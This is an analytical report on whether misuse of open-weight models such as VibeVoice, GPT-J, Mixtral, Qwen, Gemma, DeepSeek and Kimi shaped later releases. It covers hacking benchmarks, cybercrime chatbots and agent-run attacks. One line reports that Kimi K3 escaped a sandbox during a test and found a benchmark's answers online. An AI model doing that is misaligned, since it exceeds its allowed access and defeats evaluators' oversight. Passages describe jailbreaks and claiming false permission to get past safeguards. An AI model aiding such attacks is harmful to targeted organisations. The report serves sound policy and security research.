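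In December 2025, Microsoft's project page carried the remark about deepfake risks a few lines above the notice about misuse. Microsoft never wrote that the misuse had led to the redesign. A reader can reasonably infer that it did, but "deepfake risks" could also refer to the dangers that Peng and colleagues had described in August, before anyone had misused the model.

Microsoft also gave speed as a reason for the change, but speed explains only part of it. Ready-made voice files help the model start talking sooner, yet users with access to the encoder could have prepared a new voice once, in advance, and had the same short delay. Size may also have been a reason, since the first VibeVoice's encoder had about 340 million parameters and would have made a model of roughly a billion parameters about a third larger. But Microsoft could have offered the encoder as a separate download, and it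 said it left the encoder out to prevent users from making their own voices.

The new model's speed alone might have led a careful company to withhold the encoder, even if nobody had misused the first VibeVoice. From the start, Microsoft had ruled out using VibeVoice for live deepfakes on phone or video calls. The first model was built for long recordings, but the new one responds in a third of a second, which makes it much better suited to live calls. With voice copying, it would have come close to the use Microsoft had forbidden.

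Microsoft had been less careful in August 2025, when it published a model that could copy any voice and relied on a disclaimer, a watermark and a list of forbidden uses. Three months after it discovered misuse, it no longer thought those protections were enough. The misuse therefore probably contributed to the decision to withhold the encoder, though that conclusion would be seriously weakened if a plan from August 2025 already limited the streaming model to preset voices.

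## How Moonshot AI reduced hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, publishes the weights of its Kimi language models. In October 2026 it announced that it had cut hacking-related material from the training of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to make the open-weight release less dangerous. Microsoft had left a component out of its second speech model after reporting misuse of the first. Moonshot explained its change more fully than Microsoft did and measured the effect, but it seems to have acted on its own test results rather than on attacks made with its previous model, Kimi K3.

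### Kimi K3 and its new licence

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 through its apps and API on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of the weights as 1.56 terabytes. Very few people own computers that could run it, but a company with a data centre can run it and sell access. On the day the weights came out, seven providers offered K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

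Moonshot also tightened its licence. It had released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the permissive MIT licence, with the added condition that very large commercial products display the name "Kimi K2". Under the K3 licence, a business that sells hosted access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in any 12 months.

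This change was about revenue. It affects companies that compete with Moonshot's own API. It would not cover a criminal gang using K3 to break into a hospital, because the gang would not be running a $20 million hosting business. Moonshot also wrote the terms before anyone outside the company had the weights, so they were not a response to misuse of those weights.

### What British and American testers found in July

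After K3 launched but before Moonshot AI published its weights, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested its hacking ability. On 23 July, they reported that K3 was much less capable than the newest leading models but more capable than GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

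One test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model starts with a known flaw and tries to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The test measures how far the model gets: reaching the faulty code, crashing the program, reading and changing memory that should be off limits, controlling what the program does next, and finally running any code the attacker chooses.

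On cyberattack ability, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 did not reach the last stage with any of the 41 flaws, so its whole score came from earlier stages. The leading models reached the last stage with an average of 20 flaws.

The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which took 32 steps to get from first access to full control. They estimated that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while two closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

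This network was easier to attack than a real company's would be. It had no defenders or defensive software, there was no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a working attack route. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, badly defended business systems by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. They didn't need to do this with K3, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks.

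Other testers also found that K3 was improving but still behind closed models. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on a set of long hacking exercises from the security company Irregular. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 had also solved some, though the best closed models were still clearly more reliable. Shortly before the joint assessment, UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the institute as saying the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

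Moonshot published K3's weights four days after the joint assessment, on the date it had already announced. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 drew more scrutiny in August when it escaped from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) during a test and found a benchmark's answers online.

### Where the hacking ability came from

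Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It had put the weights on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the work a developer does on a model after its main training run. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot did this across hundreds of fields at once.

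As the extra training grew, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot attributed the improvement to security material mixed into the general mid-training data and to some security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. Mid-training is a stage of further training on selected data between the main run and the final tuning.

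Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. That is a little generous, since somebody must have included the security tasks in the exercises. But a company could do this without wanting to build a hacking tool, because a programmer who learns to recognise a dangerous memory error to fix it has also learned most of what an attacker needs to find one.

For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. This data filtering could only limit what the extra training added. K3.1 Pro was built on K3, so it probably retained whatever K3 had learned about security during its main training.

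### How much the filter changed

To measure the effect of removing the security data, Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a version trained with that data left in. It used its own test, based on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the software's usual protections switched on. For each task, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice on the target.

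| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved, if the test had 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | 19 |

The filter lowered the score by 9.5 points, raising the share of tasks the model failed from about one in ten to about one in five. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Its score was 47.7 points higher than K3's and would have been 57.2 points higher without the filter, so filtering prevented about a sixth of the increase.

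Even that may overstate how much is known. All four percentages are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, as the last column shows, though 42 or 63 tasks would fit equally well. If there were only 21, the filter's measured effect was two tasks, a difference that could easily be luck.

The test may also have understated how much ability the filtered model lost, because it included a hint and the source code, which may have made up for some of what the filter removed. The difference between the two versions might be larger for an attacker who starts without a hint. Maier's account doesn't mention any test of that, or of how quickly someone could restore the lost ability by fine-tuning the model on security data.

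Casper and colleagues left open whether filtering can help with hacking, and Moonshot's comparison suggests that it helps a little. To remove more of the hacking ability, a developer would probably have to filter the main training data as well, and might have to give up some of the coding skill that makes the model worth using.

### A limit that moves with the best models

Moonshot also announced that it aims not to publish open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). As evidence that K3.1 Pro met this aim, Moonshot said the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

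Despite the word "absolute", this rule is relative, because it limits an open-weight model by comparing it with the best model anywhere, which keeps improving. Suppose the leading closed model can break into 20 of 100 test systems in January and 80 in December. The rule would allow an open-weight model that can break into 19 in January and one that can break into 79 in December. The developer would have kept its promise both times, but a hospital that had not improved its defences would be in much more danger. Moonshot, for example, considered K3.1 Pro acceptable even though it solved 81% of the tasks, up from a third for K3 three months earlier.

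Under this rule, Moonshot's limit on hacking ability in its open models rises if another company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, releases a model that is much better at hacking. OpenAI had used a similar comparison for gpt-oss, but it compared that model mainly with other open-weight models and also applied a fixed threshold.

The comparison with closed models also leaves out safeguards. Even with the same ability as a closed model, an open-weight model gives attackers more freedom because, as UK AISI points out, its developer cannot monitor or ban everyone who uses it.

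Moonshot's best argument is that defenders need these abilities too. Many organisations run old software that rarely gets a security review, and an open-weight model could help them inspect it. Moonshot thinks these abilities should spread gradually, and a delay of a few months gives software makers time to use closed models to find and fix flaws first. The delay would help most with widely used software whose makers issue fixes quickly, though it would do less for an organisation that takes a year to install them.

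The rule also may not have required the filter. If the best closed model solved 95% of Moonshot's tasks, for instance, the unfiltered version would have been behind it too. Moonshot would have needed the filter to comply only if the closed models it used for comparison scored between the filtered and unfiltered versions.

### Independent tests of K3.1 Pro

Outside testers have confirmed that K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than K3. The AI testing company Artificial Analysis tried the hosted version when it came out, before Moonshot published the weights. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro scored 64% on the company's combined index of security tests, up from 41% for K3. On one individual security test, the score rose from 58% to 95%.

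DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also an open-weight model, scored 57% on the combined index, below K3.1 Pro. It had scored slightly higher than K3.1 Pro in Moonshot's own test. Different tests can easily rank two such models differently, but Moonshot chose the test that supported its claim of restraint.

In December, UK AISI tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with better security than the one it used in July. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. Mythos 5 is a closed Anthropic model from June 2026 and is not the company's most capable.

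One of the networks, which UK AISI named Doing Life, imitates a small company that follows basic security advice, with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled. K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With so few attempts, this is effectively a tie. Neither model could finish the hardest network. Each successful run cost about $42, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

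UK AISI tested K3.1 Pro through an API rather than running the downloaded weights. The result probably applies to the weights too, because Moonshot presented them as the weights of the model it already offered through its API. UK AISI had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but left K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks.

These results are broadly consistent with Moonshot's rule. K3.1 Pro extended what open-weight models can do, which the rule evidently allows, but it did not extend the overall frontier, since it matched a closed model released about four months earlier. UK AISI thinks open models' ability has increased while the gap between open and closed models has stayed about the same, as one would expect if developers followed a rule like Moonshot's. The tests can't show whether the filter worked, because UK AISI had no unfiltered version to compare.

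### Did misuse of K3 lead to the filter?

Maier, AsiaOne and Constantin mention no real attack made with K3 in their accounts of Moonshot's announcement. The reasons they report are about what K3.1 Pro could do and what someone might do with it. Moonshot runs K3 for its own customers and may have kept quiet about some of them trying to break into systems, but it had little reason to. It was willing to publish its model's score on an exploit test, and mentioning the hackers would have strengthened its case for the filter.

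Moonshot's measurements are a better explanation for the decision. During training, it noticed that hacking ability was rising, identified the data responsible and removed it. The change fits the problem closely, as Stability AI's removal of explicit images did, but Moonshot found the problem through testing. By the standard used for the other developers, this is a response to feared rather than observed misuse.

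The July assessment may have encouraged Moonshot to look at hacking ability. Two governments had just tested K3 specifically for hacking, and Moonshot could expect them to test its next model too. But K3's scores were low enough to be reassuring, and the more awkward finding was that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. If Moonshot had been responding directly to that criticism, it would probably have trained K3.1 Pro to refuse such requests, but in December the model still refused nothing. Refusals do little to protect downloaded weights, which is a defensible reason for leaving them out, but they would have been useful in the hosted version.

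China's government proposed export controls on 16 October, a week before the launch. AsiaOne reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. These rules would matter to a Chinese company about to release a strong hacking model for worldwide download, but Moonshot had to remove the data before training the model, and it could hardly have finished that training in a week. The draft could have led Moonshot to filter the data only if the company had known about it well in advance. It could more easily have affected how prominently Moonshot described the filter in its announcement.

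American pressure had started earlier, which makes it harder to rule out. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, or training its own models on the outputs of American ones. Lawfare reported at the time that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said Moonshot could face sanctions or be placed on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to a foreign organisation. The White House also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

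Neither accusation was about hacking, so removing security data does not address them. It might still have helped Moonshot look responsible while American officials were arguing over Chinese open-weight models. The filter also did less harm to the product than Stability AI's, which had made ordinary pictures of people worse and angered users. Moonshot kept the coding skills that customers pay for, and it reported that K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, a leading Anthropic model, on one coding test.

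Reputation was therefore probably part of the reason, but it does not explain everything Moonshot did. Moonshot published a comparison showing that the filtered model still solved four-fifths of the tasks. A company interested only in good publicity could have announced the filter and left out those numbers.

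## Reported misuse with no known effect on later releases

Stability AI, Microsoft and Moonshot AI each changed a later model in a way that made one kind of misuse harder, whether or not misuse prompted the change. A list of only these cases would overstate how often misuse affects later releases, because developers announce changes but rarely announce a decision not to change anything.

Security researchers or officials have reported harmful use of EleutherAI's GPT-J, Mistral AI's Mixtral, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, Google's Gemma and, in 2026, DeepSeek's models. None of these developers is known to have changed a later open-weight release because of it. These cases can't show how often developers respond, since they include only harm that somebody noticed and could link to a specific model.

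"No known effect" covers two situations. Sometimes outsiders can compare a developer's next release with the last one and see that its openness, licence and safeguards did not change. More often they have too little information to know whether anything changed. For example, they might not know if a developer had quietly removed a collection of malware from its training data.

### WormGPT and GPT-J

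In 2021, the research group EleutherAI published GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Two years later, a seller on HackForums, a forum with a busy trade in cybercrime tools, advertised a chatbot called WormGPT that would help with "all sorts of illegal stuff". The security company SlashNext got access to WormGPT and reported that it was based on GPT-J, according to Security Affairs. SlashNext asked it to write an email tricking an employee into paying a fake invoice, and found the result remarkably persuasive.

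Krebs on Security (2023), a news site about computer crime, identified and interviewed the seller, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. He said that WormGPT had used GPT-J since its launch and had about 200 paying customers. Most of this evidence comes from the seller, and SlashNext may have relied on his word too. But a seller lying about the model would probably have picked a more impressive one, since GPT-J was two years old and had about 3% as many parameters as GPT-3.

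The seller then restricted WormGPT himself, telling Krebs on Security that he had blocked subjects including ransomware, kidnapping and financial crime. Customers had been trying to use it for ransomware and phishing. On the forums, though, he was still promising malware that antivirus programs would miss. WormGPT closed on 8 August 2023, the day the interview appeared, and its makers blamed the publicity (Simonovich, 2025, *Cato CTRL Threat Research*).

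The Krebs on Security article includes no comment from EleutherAI. It provides fairly good evidence that people misused GPT-J, but no evidence about whether EleutherAI considered the case when it planned later models, so the misuse may still have influenced them.

EleutherAI could reasonably have argued for doing nothing. The seller of WormGPT said it was no different from "any other uncensored AI", or from ChatGPT with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). If he was right, GPT-J added little risk by 2023, and withholding EleutherAI's next model would not have stopped a seller like him. But he had reason to play down his product to a journalist, and to exaggerate it to customers.

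### Did EleutherAI's biology filter answer WormGPT?

In 2025 EleutherAI published models with an unusual safeguard, filtered training data. The models came from *Deep Ignorance*, a study by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues on which EleutherAI researchers worked with the UK AI Security Institute. They appeared two years after WormGPT, so a reader might count them as a response to misuse.

The filter removed text about dangerous biology so that the models would know less that could help someone make a biological weapon, whereas WormGPT's customers wanted fraudulent emails and malware. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not harm the models' unrelated abilities, so the filtered models could presumably write a fake invoice as well as unfiltered ones. The researchers were trying to prevent a harm they anticipated, and no known misuse of an EleutherAI model had involved biological weapons.

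Data filtering would also have been a poor response to WormGPT. Making a dangerous virus takes specialist knowledge, which a developer can try to leave out of the training data, but defrauding a company mostly takes a false but otherwise ordinary business email. A fraudulent request to pay an invoice can be identical to a real one except for the account number, so no filter can remove a model's ability to write fraudulent requests while leaving its ability to write real ones.

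Malware is a more promising target because it does require specialist knowledge, though Moonshot's filter for Kimi K3.1 Pro had only a modest effect.

### A later WormGPT built on Mixtral

After the original service closed, other sellers used the name WormGPT for their own chatbots. According to CyberScoop, these products are usually cobbled together from open-source models and other tools. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, gained access to two that sellers had advertised on BreachForums, another criminal forum, and got both to reveal information about their underlying models.

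One of the chatbots, advertised in February 2025, ran on Grok, which the seller accessed through the API of its developer, xAI. The other dated from October 2024 and ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. That chatbot's Telegram channel had about 7,500 members, though many of them may never have paid for anything.

Simonovich had two kinds of evidence that the chatbot used Mixtral. The seller's hidden instructions told it not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model". Its answers also included technical details that match Mixtral's design, such as the use of two "experts" for each token, meaning that each piece of text goes through only two of the model's several specialised parts.

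The hidden instructions are better evidence than what the chatbot said about itself, since a chatbot may repeat a description of another model from its training data. The seller wrote the instructions and did not expect customers to see them, so he had no obvious reason to mention Mixtral unless he was using it. Simonovich identified the model with "high confidence", which seems fair.

It is less clear whether the seller downloaded the weights or rented access from a company that hosted them. Simonovich thought the chatbot's malicious behaviour came from the hidden instructions and probably also from fine-tuning on illicit data. If it came mostly from the instructions, stronger refusal training in Mixtral might have made the seller's job a little harder, though anyone with the weights could have removed that training.

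Both chatbots wrote a phishing email and a program to collect passwords when Simonovich asked. The Grok chatbot shows that a seller could offer much the same service without open weights, though in that case xAI could close the seller's account.

Simonovich's report includes no reply from Mistral and does not discuss the company's later models. The report came out in June 2025, about eight months after the chatbot appeared, so models Mistral released in between could not have been a response to the report. As with GPT-J, there is decent evidence of misuse but not enough information to say whether the developer did anything differently afterwards.

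### Russian malware that used Qwen

The evidence that attackers misused one of Alibaba's models is stronger because two separate organisations examined the malware and named the same model. CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), an alert from the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, describes emails sent to government bodies in July 2025. They came from a hijacked account, appeared to be from a ministry official and carried malware that CERT-UA called LAMEHUG.

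LAMEHUG sent written descriptions of tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model for programming, which turned them into commands. The program then ran the commands on the victim's computer to collect information about the system and copy documents. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) describes as controlled by Russian special services. (SSSCIP is the government agency that CERT-UA belongs to.)

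Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) covers the same program under the name PROMPTSTEAL. Google's researchers also attributed it to APT28 and said it was the first malware they had seen query a language model during a live operation. They found newer versions too, which suggests the attackers thought the method was worth developing.

The attack became famous for being the first, but Qwen may not have added much to it. Listing a computer's hardware and copying its documents are routine tasks, and a competent programmer could have written the commands in advance. One possible advantage of using Qwen is that the commands did not have to be stored in the malware, where security software might have recognised them.

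LAMEHUG accessed Qwen through Hugging Face's API, so the attackers did not need to run the model themselves. They probably used stolen access tokens (the codes that identify a paying or registered user). Hugging Face could cancel those tokens, but Alibaba, which had published the weights, had no control over the API.

Google found another piece of malware, still experimental, that used Gemini, a model Google hosts itself. Google disabled the accounts and other resources connected with the malware and used what it had learned to strengthen its classifiers and the model. Alibaba could have made similar changes only to a later Qwen model.

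### What Alibaba released next

CERT-UA published its alert on 17 July 2025. Five days later, Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder, a much larger programming model, with open weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Willison, 2025, *Qwen3-Coder*). Alibaba Cloud promoted it as able to handle complex programming work with little supervision. The release is weak evidence that Alibaba was indifferent to the attack, because the company must have trained the model before the alert came out. Alibaba could still have delayed the release, but five days would have been very little time to investigate a case that involved another company's service.

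Qwen3-Coder-Next is a fairer comparison. The Qwen team described it in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), eight months after the alert. Alibaba again published the weights, releasing both the finished model and the base version, which has not had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

The Qwen team trained the model to write secure code and repair vulnerabilities, and checked that the results were both safe and functional. This helps programmers avoid publishing software with dangerous flaws, but it does not stop a spy from using the model to copy someone's documents. It could also help attackers, since Moonshot had found that training on security tasks made its own model better at hacking.

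The team also used training data focused on "safety behaviors", which may have included refusing harmful requests, but the phrase is too general to connect with LAMEHUG. Training the model to refuse harmful requests would have had trouble stopping this attack anyway, because an IT administrator might have a good reason to request the same commands for listing hardware or copying files, and nothing in the request showed whose computer it was.

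Alibaba kept releasing open-weight models after the attack. In August 2026 the company said it had published more than 460 Qwen models and that people had downloaded its open-weight models more than 3 billion times in six months, Fortune (2026) reports. Hugging Face's 2026 download counts were 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. With such a large lead, Alibaba had a lot to lose by restricting its models, and one attack that made light use of an old model was unlikely to change its policy.

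The Qwen case therefore comes close to showing that Alibaba's openness did not change after the misuse. There is less evidence about safeguards. Alibaba has made no known public statement about the malware, and it could have changed its training data or refusal training without explaining why.

### Gemma and the senator's complaint

In late 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, had generated a false criminal accusation against her, with links to news articles that did not exist. Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers can try out its models. Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* reproduces a statement of 1 November in which Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, and that it had "never intended this". Gemma remained available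 through an API.

This event was harmful, but it was closer to an accident than to misuse. Somebody asked a question and the model gave a false and damaging answer, but the user was not trying to spread a lie. It could be called misuse in a narrow sense, because AI Studio required users to confirm that they were developers, and a member of the public who did so falsely was breaking a condition of access. In its statement, Google emphasized that the wrong people were using the tool.

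*Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, presents her second letter to Google, dated 21 November. She was not satisfied with Google's earlier reply. By her account, the company had said that all large language models sometimes invent facts and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was a sufficient remedy. It had also acknowledged that developers could still get Gemma and had already built its weights into hundreds of applications.

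She was right that the removal did nothing about those copies. Her claim that Google could have prevented the problem is less convincing. She cited as proof that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not invent an accusation when given the same question. But Gemini is a different model, and Google can check its answers on its own servers before users see them. A developer who downloads Gemma may not run any such check.

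Blackburn wanted Google to shut its models down until it could control them. Google instead withdrew the most visible form of hosted access and left the weights available, much as Meta had done with Galactica in 2022. The complaint did not stop Google from later publishing the weights of Gemma 4.

The senator's complaint could have influenced how Google trained Gemma 4, but this would be very hard to establish from outside the company. Every developer wants its models to make fewer false statements, so if Gemma 4 turned out to be more accurate about public figures than earlier versions, ordinary technical progress would explain the improvement at least as well. A rule specifically about accusing named people of crimes would be better evidence, particularly if Google mentioned the complaint when introducing it.

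### Attacks with DeepSeek in 2026

In the clearest case from 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an attacker's AI agent had started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed the attacker's whole workspace to the internet. This mistake let the researchers read the agent's instructions, target lists and logs. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, dates their report to 30 July.

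The attacker, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, had connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model use a computer. In a May 2026 session, the model looked for systems with known flaws, downloaded published attack code and tried to use it. When one approach failed, it compared ten types of software and picked a new target. It found 25,209 possible systems in China, sampled about 100 and identified three running vulnerable versions.

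All the attacks the model ran by itself failed, because the targets required a login or lacked a setting the attack depended on. The attacker then stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems by hand. Unit 42 thought the model had come close to succeeding and would have broken into targets with weaker settings. It also estimated the model had done hundreds of hours of target selection in minutes.

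This attack has little to do with open weights, because the attacker used DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have watched the requests and closed the account. The attacker had also tried OpenAI's models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused requests that broke its rules and that it had disabled an account it believed was connected to the campaign. Unit 42 suspected that the attacker settled on DeepSeek because it was the most permissive option. The obvious lesson for DeepSeek would be to supervise its service more closely, which would not require changing the weights it publishes.

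The attacker had also set up several other Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi, but had barely used them. The session took place two months before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, so it is not the missing evidence that misuse of K3 led Moonshot to filter the training data for K3.1 Pro.

Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (August 2026) reports findings by TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI for routine tasks and for developing malware. AI may not account for the whole increase, because the groups could also have grown for other reasons. TeamT5 said that DeepSeek's models were popular with Chinese hackers because they performed well and were easy to customise. Open weights would help an attacker most with customisation, but the researchers could not always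 tell which model a group had used.

Investigators also could not identify the model used in a more damaging attack on Taiwan's government in July. According to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), the Israeli security firm Dream found that up to eight AI agents had worked for four days, broken into at least 85 accounts and taken more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by claiming they had permission to test the systems. Dream did identify the open-source programs that coordinated the agents.

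No developer can be expected to respond to an attack that nobody has traced to its model, though it might know more than the investigators if the attackers used its servers. Lee, who works on technology and geopolitics at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, complains that Chinese AI companies do not report criminal use of their products. If that is right, DeepSeek's lack of any public response is weak evidence of what the company knows or has decided to do.

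It is also too early to expect much effect on releases. If DeepSeek decided to remove hacking material from its main training data because of the reports from the summer of 2026, the first model trained without it might not appear until 2027.

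## Whether developers' own monitoring has informed releases

DeepSeek can learn from the attacks of 2026 only if someone at the company finds out about them and tells the people planning its next model. Post-release monitoring, a developer's efforts to learn how people use a published model, is meant to make that more likely. For it to affect a later release in a way outsiders can see, six things have to happen:

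1. Someone misuses the model.
2. Someone else notices the harm.
3. An investigator traces it to that particular model.
4. The developer hears of the case and keeps a record of it.
5. The people who decide on the next release use that record.
6. The developer mentions the misuse when it explains the release.

Cases of misuse are lost at every step between the crime and the people planning a developer's next release. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that criminals misuse a model in 100 serious cases. Investigators notice 40 and trace 10 of them to the model, the developer hears of 5, and its release planners read about 2. They could easily conclude that misuse is rare. Nobody knows the real numbers for any open-weight model.

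A developer can also act on evidence of misuse without saying so in its documents, so the lack of a mention does not prove that it ignored the evidence.

### Why developers see so little

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the US president from a Commerce Department agency, points out that people can run open-weight models without sharing any data with the developer. Hospitals and banks may choose them for this reason. If a developer made its model send usage data back, many legitimate users would stop using it, and a criminal could remove the reporting anyway.

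Very large models are a partial exception, because their users are more likely to depend on commercial data centres. Most users of Kimi K3, for example, probably rent access from a company that could watch for abuse. But that company is often not Moonshot, and it may have no reason to tell Moonshot what it sees.

Someone who notices a harmful text or recording still has to work out which model produced it. Tse and colleagues describe two aids, watermarks and fingerprints. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output, and a fingerprint is a signal in the model that shows which original an altered copy came from. Users can remove a watermark by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights or changing the software that runs it, and can get around a fingerprint with some effort. Microsoft put an inaudible watermark in VibeVoice's recordings but has never said whether this helped it find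 the misuse.

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers also collect indirect evidence by studying the abuse of similar hosted models, looking for altered copies on public sites, and sharing warnings with one another. Searching public sites would find many of the models whose safeguards people have removed with programs like Heretic, but not a model that a well-funded group altered and kept private.

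Abuse of hosted models is probably the most informative of these, because a hosted developer can read what users ask for. OpenAI stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3 and found kinds of abuse it had not expected. Another company about to publish the weights of a similar model could have used those findings, but they would have been incomplete, because people often use open weights for things that a hosted service would refuse or notice.

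### Who finds the misuse in practice

Outsiders found most of the misuse that has become public.

| Misuse | Who reported it | What connected it to the model |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, built on GPT-J | A security company and a news site | Mainly the seller's own account |
| A later WormGPT, built on Mixtral | A security company | The seller's hidden instructions and technical details in the answers |
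| ChatBIT, built on LLaMA | Reuters and a think tank researcher | A paper by the people who built it |
| Abuse imagery made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory | Research on offender communities |
| LAMEHUG malware, which used Qwen | Ukraine's computer emergency team and Google | Analysis of the malware |
| Attacks with a DeepSeek model | Unit 42 | Logs that the attacker exposed by mistake |
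| Misuse of VibeVoice | Microsoft | Microsoft has not said |

VibeVoice is the only one of these cases in which the developer itself reported the misuse. In several of the others, investigators could name the model because the people misusing it had revealed which one they used. Investigators could not name the model behind the agents that attacked Taiwan's government in July 2026, because the attackers had not revealed it.

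The public evidence therefore probably includes too many careless or talkative people and too few competent ones. It is also skewed towards newsworthy cases, because a newspaper will report a military chatbot or the first malware of its kind but is unlikely to report one more fake invoice.

Rival laboratories are an odd source because they have a motive to embarrass one another, but they also have the skill to analyse an attack and can compare it with abuse of their own services. Google's report on LAMEHUG is more credible because it also describes malware that used Google's own model, Gemini.

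Outsiders who find misuse may not tell the developer what they found. EleutherAI and Mistral could have read about the two WormGPT cases, but nothing public shows that anyone gave them the details needed to investigate.

Outside evidence also tends to arrive late. Thorn and the Stanford researchers published their findings on Stable Diffusion ten months after its release. WormGPT appeared two years after GPT-J. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro only about three months after Kimi K3. A developer working at that speed could publish several models before outsiders documented what people did with the first.

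### What Meta has written about learning from use

Meta has published model weights for years and has described how it decides on releases. In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) wrote that it was "necessary to observe models in their deployed context". These observations were meant to help it judge whether the safeguards on released models were adequate and whether the framework needed changing.

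The framework's part on approving releases was narrower. It listed the risk assessment, the results of tests during training and the safeguards Meta had added, but not incidents involving earlier models. Meta also named better "post-release monitoring of open source AI models" as a subject for future research. It had already published several generations of Llama by then, so it was relying on observation while acknowledging that it still needed better methods for it.

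Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), which announced the framework, also argued that publishing models helped the company anticipate risks because it could learn from outsiders' independent assessments. Those assessments can be useful tests, but a company could receive many of them without learning of any actual misuse.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the first version in April 2026 and is more specific about how Meta considers observed misuse. Before approving a model, Meta now reviews the risk remaining after safeguards, and this review considers "reported incidents from other relevant models". Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk then decides whether to approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. If Meta follows the procedure, the people who can stop a release will have information about incidents when they decide.

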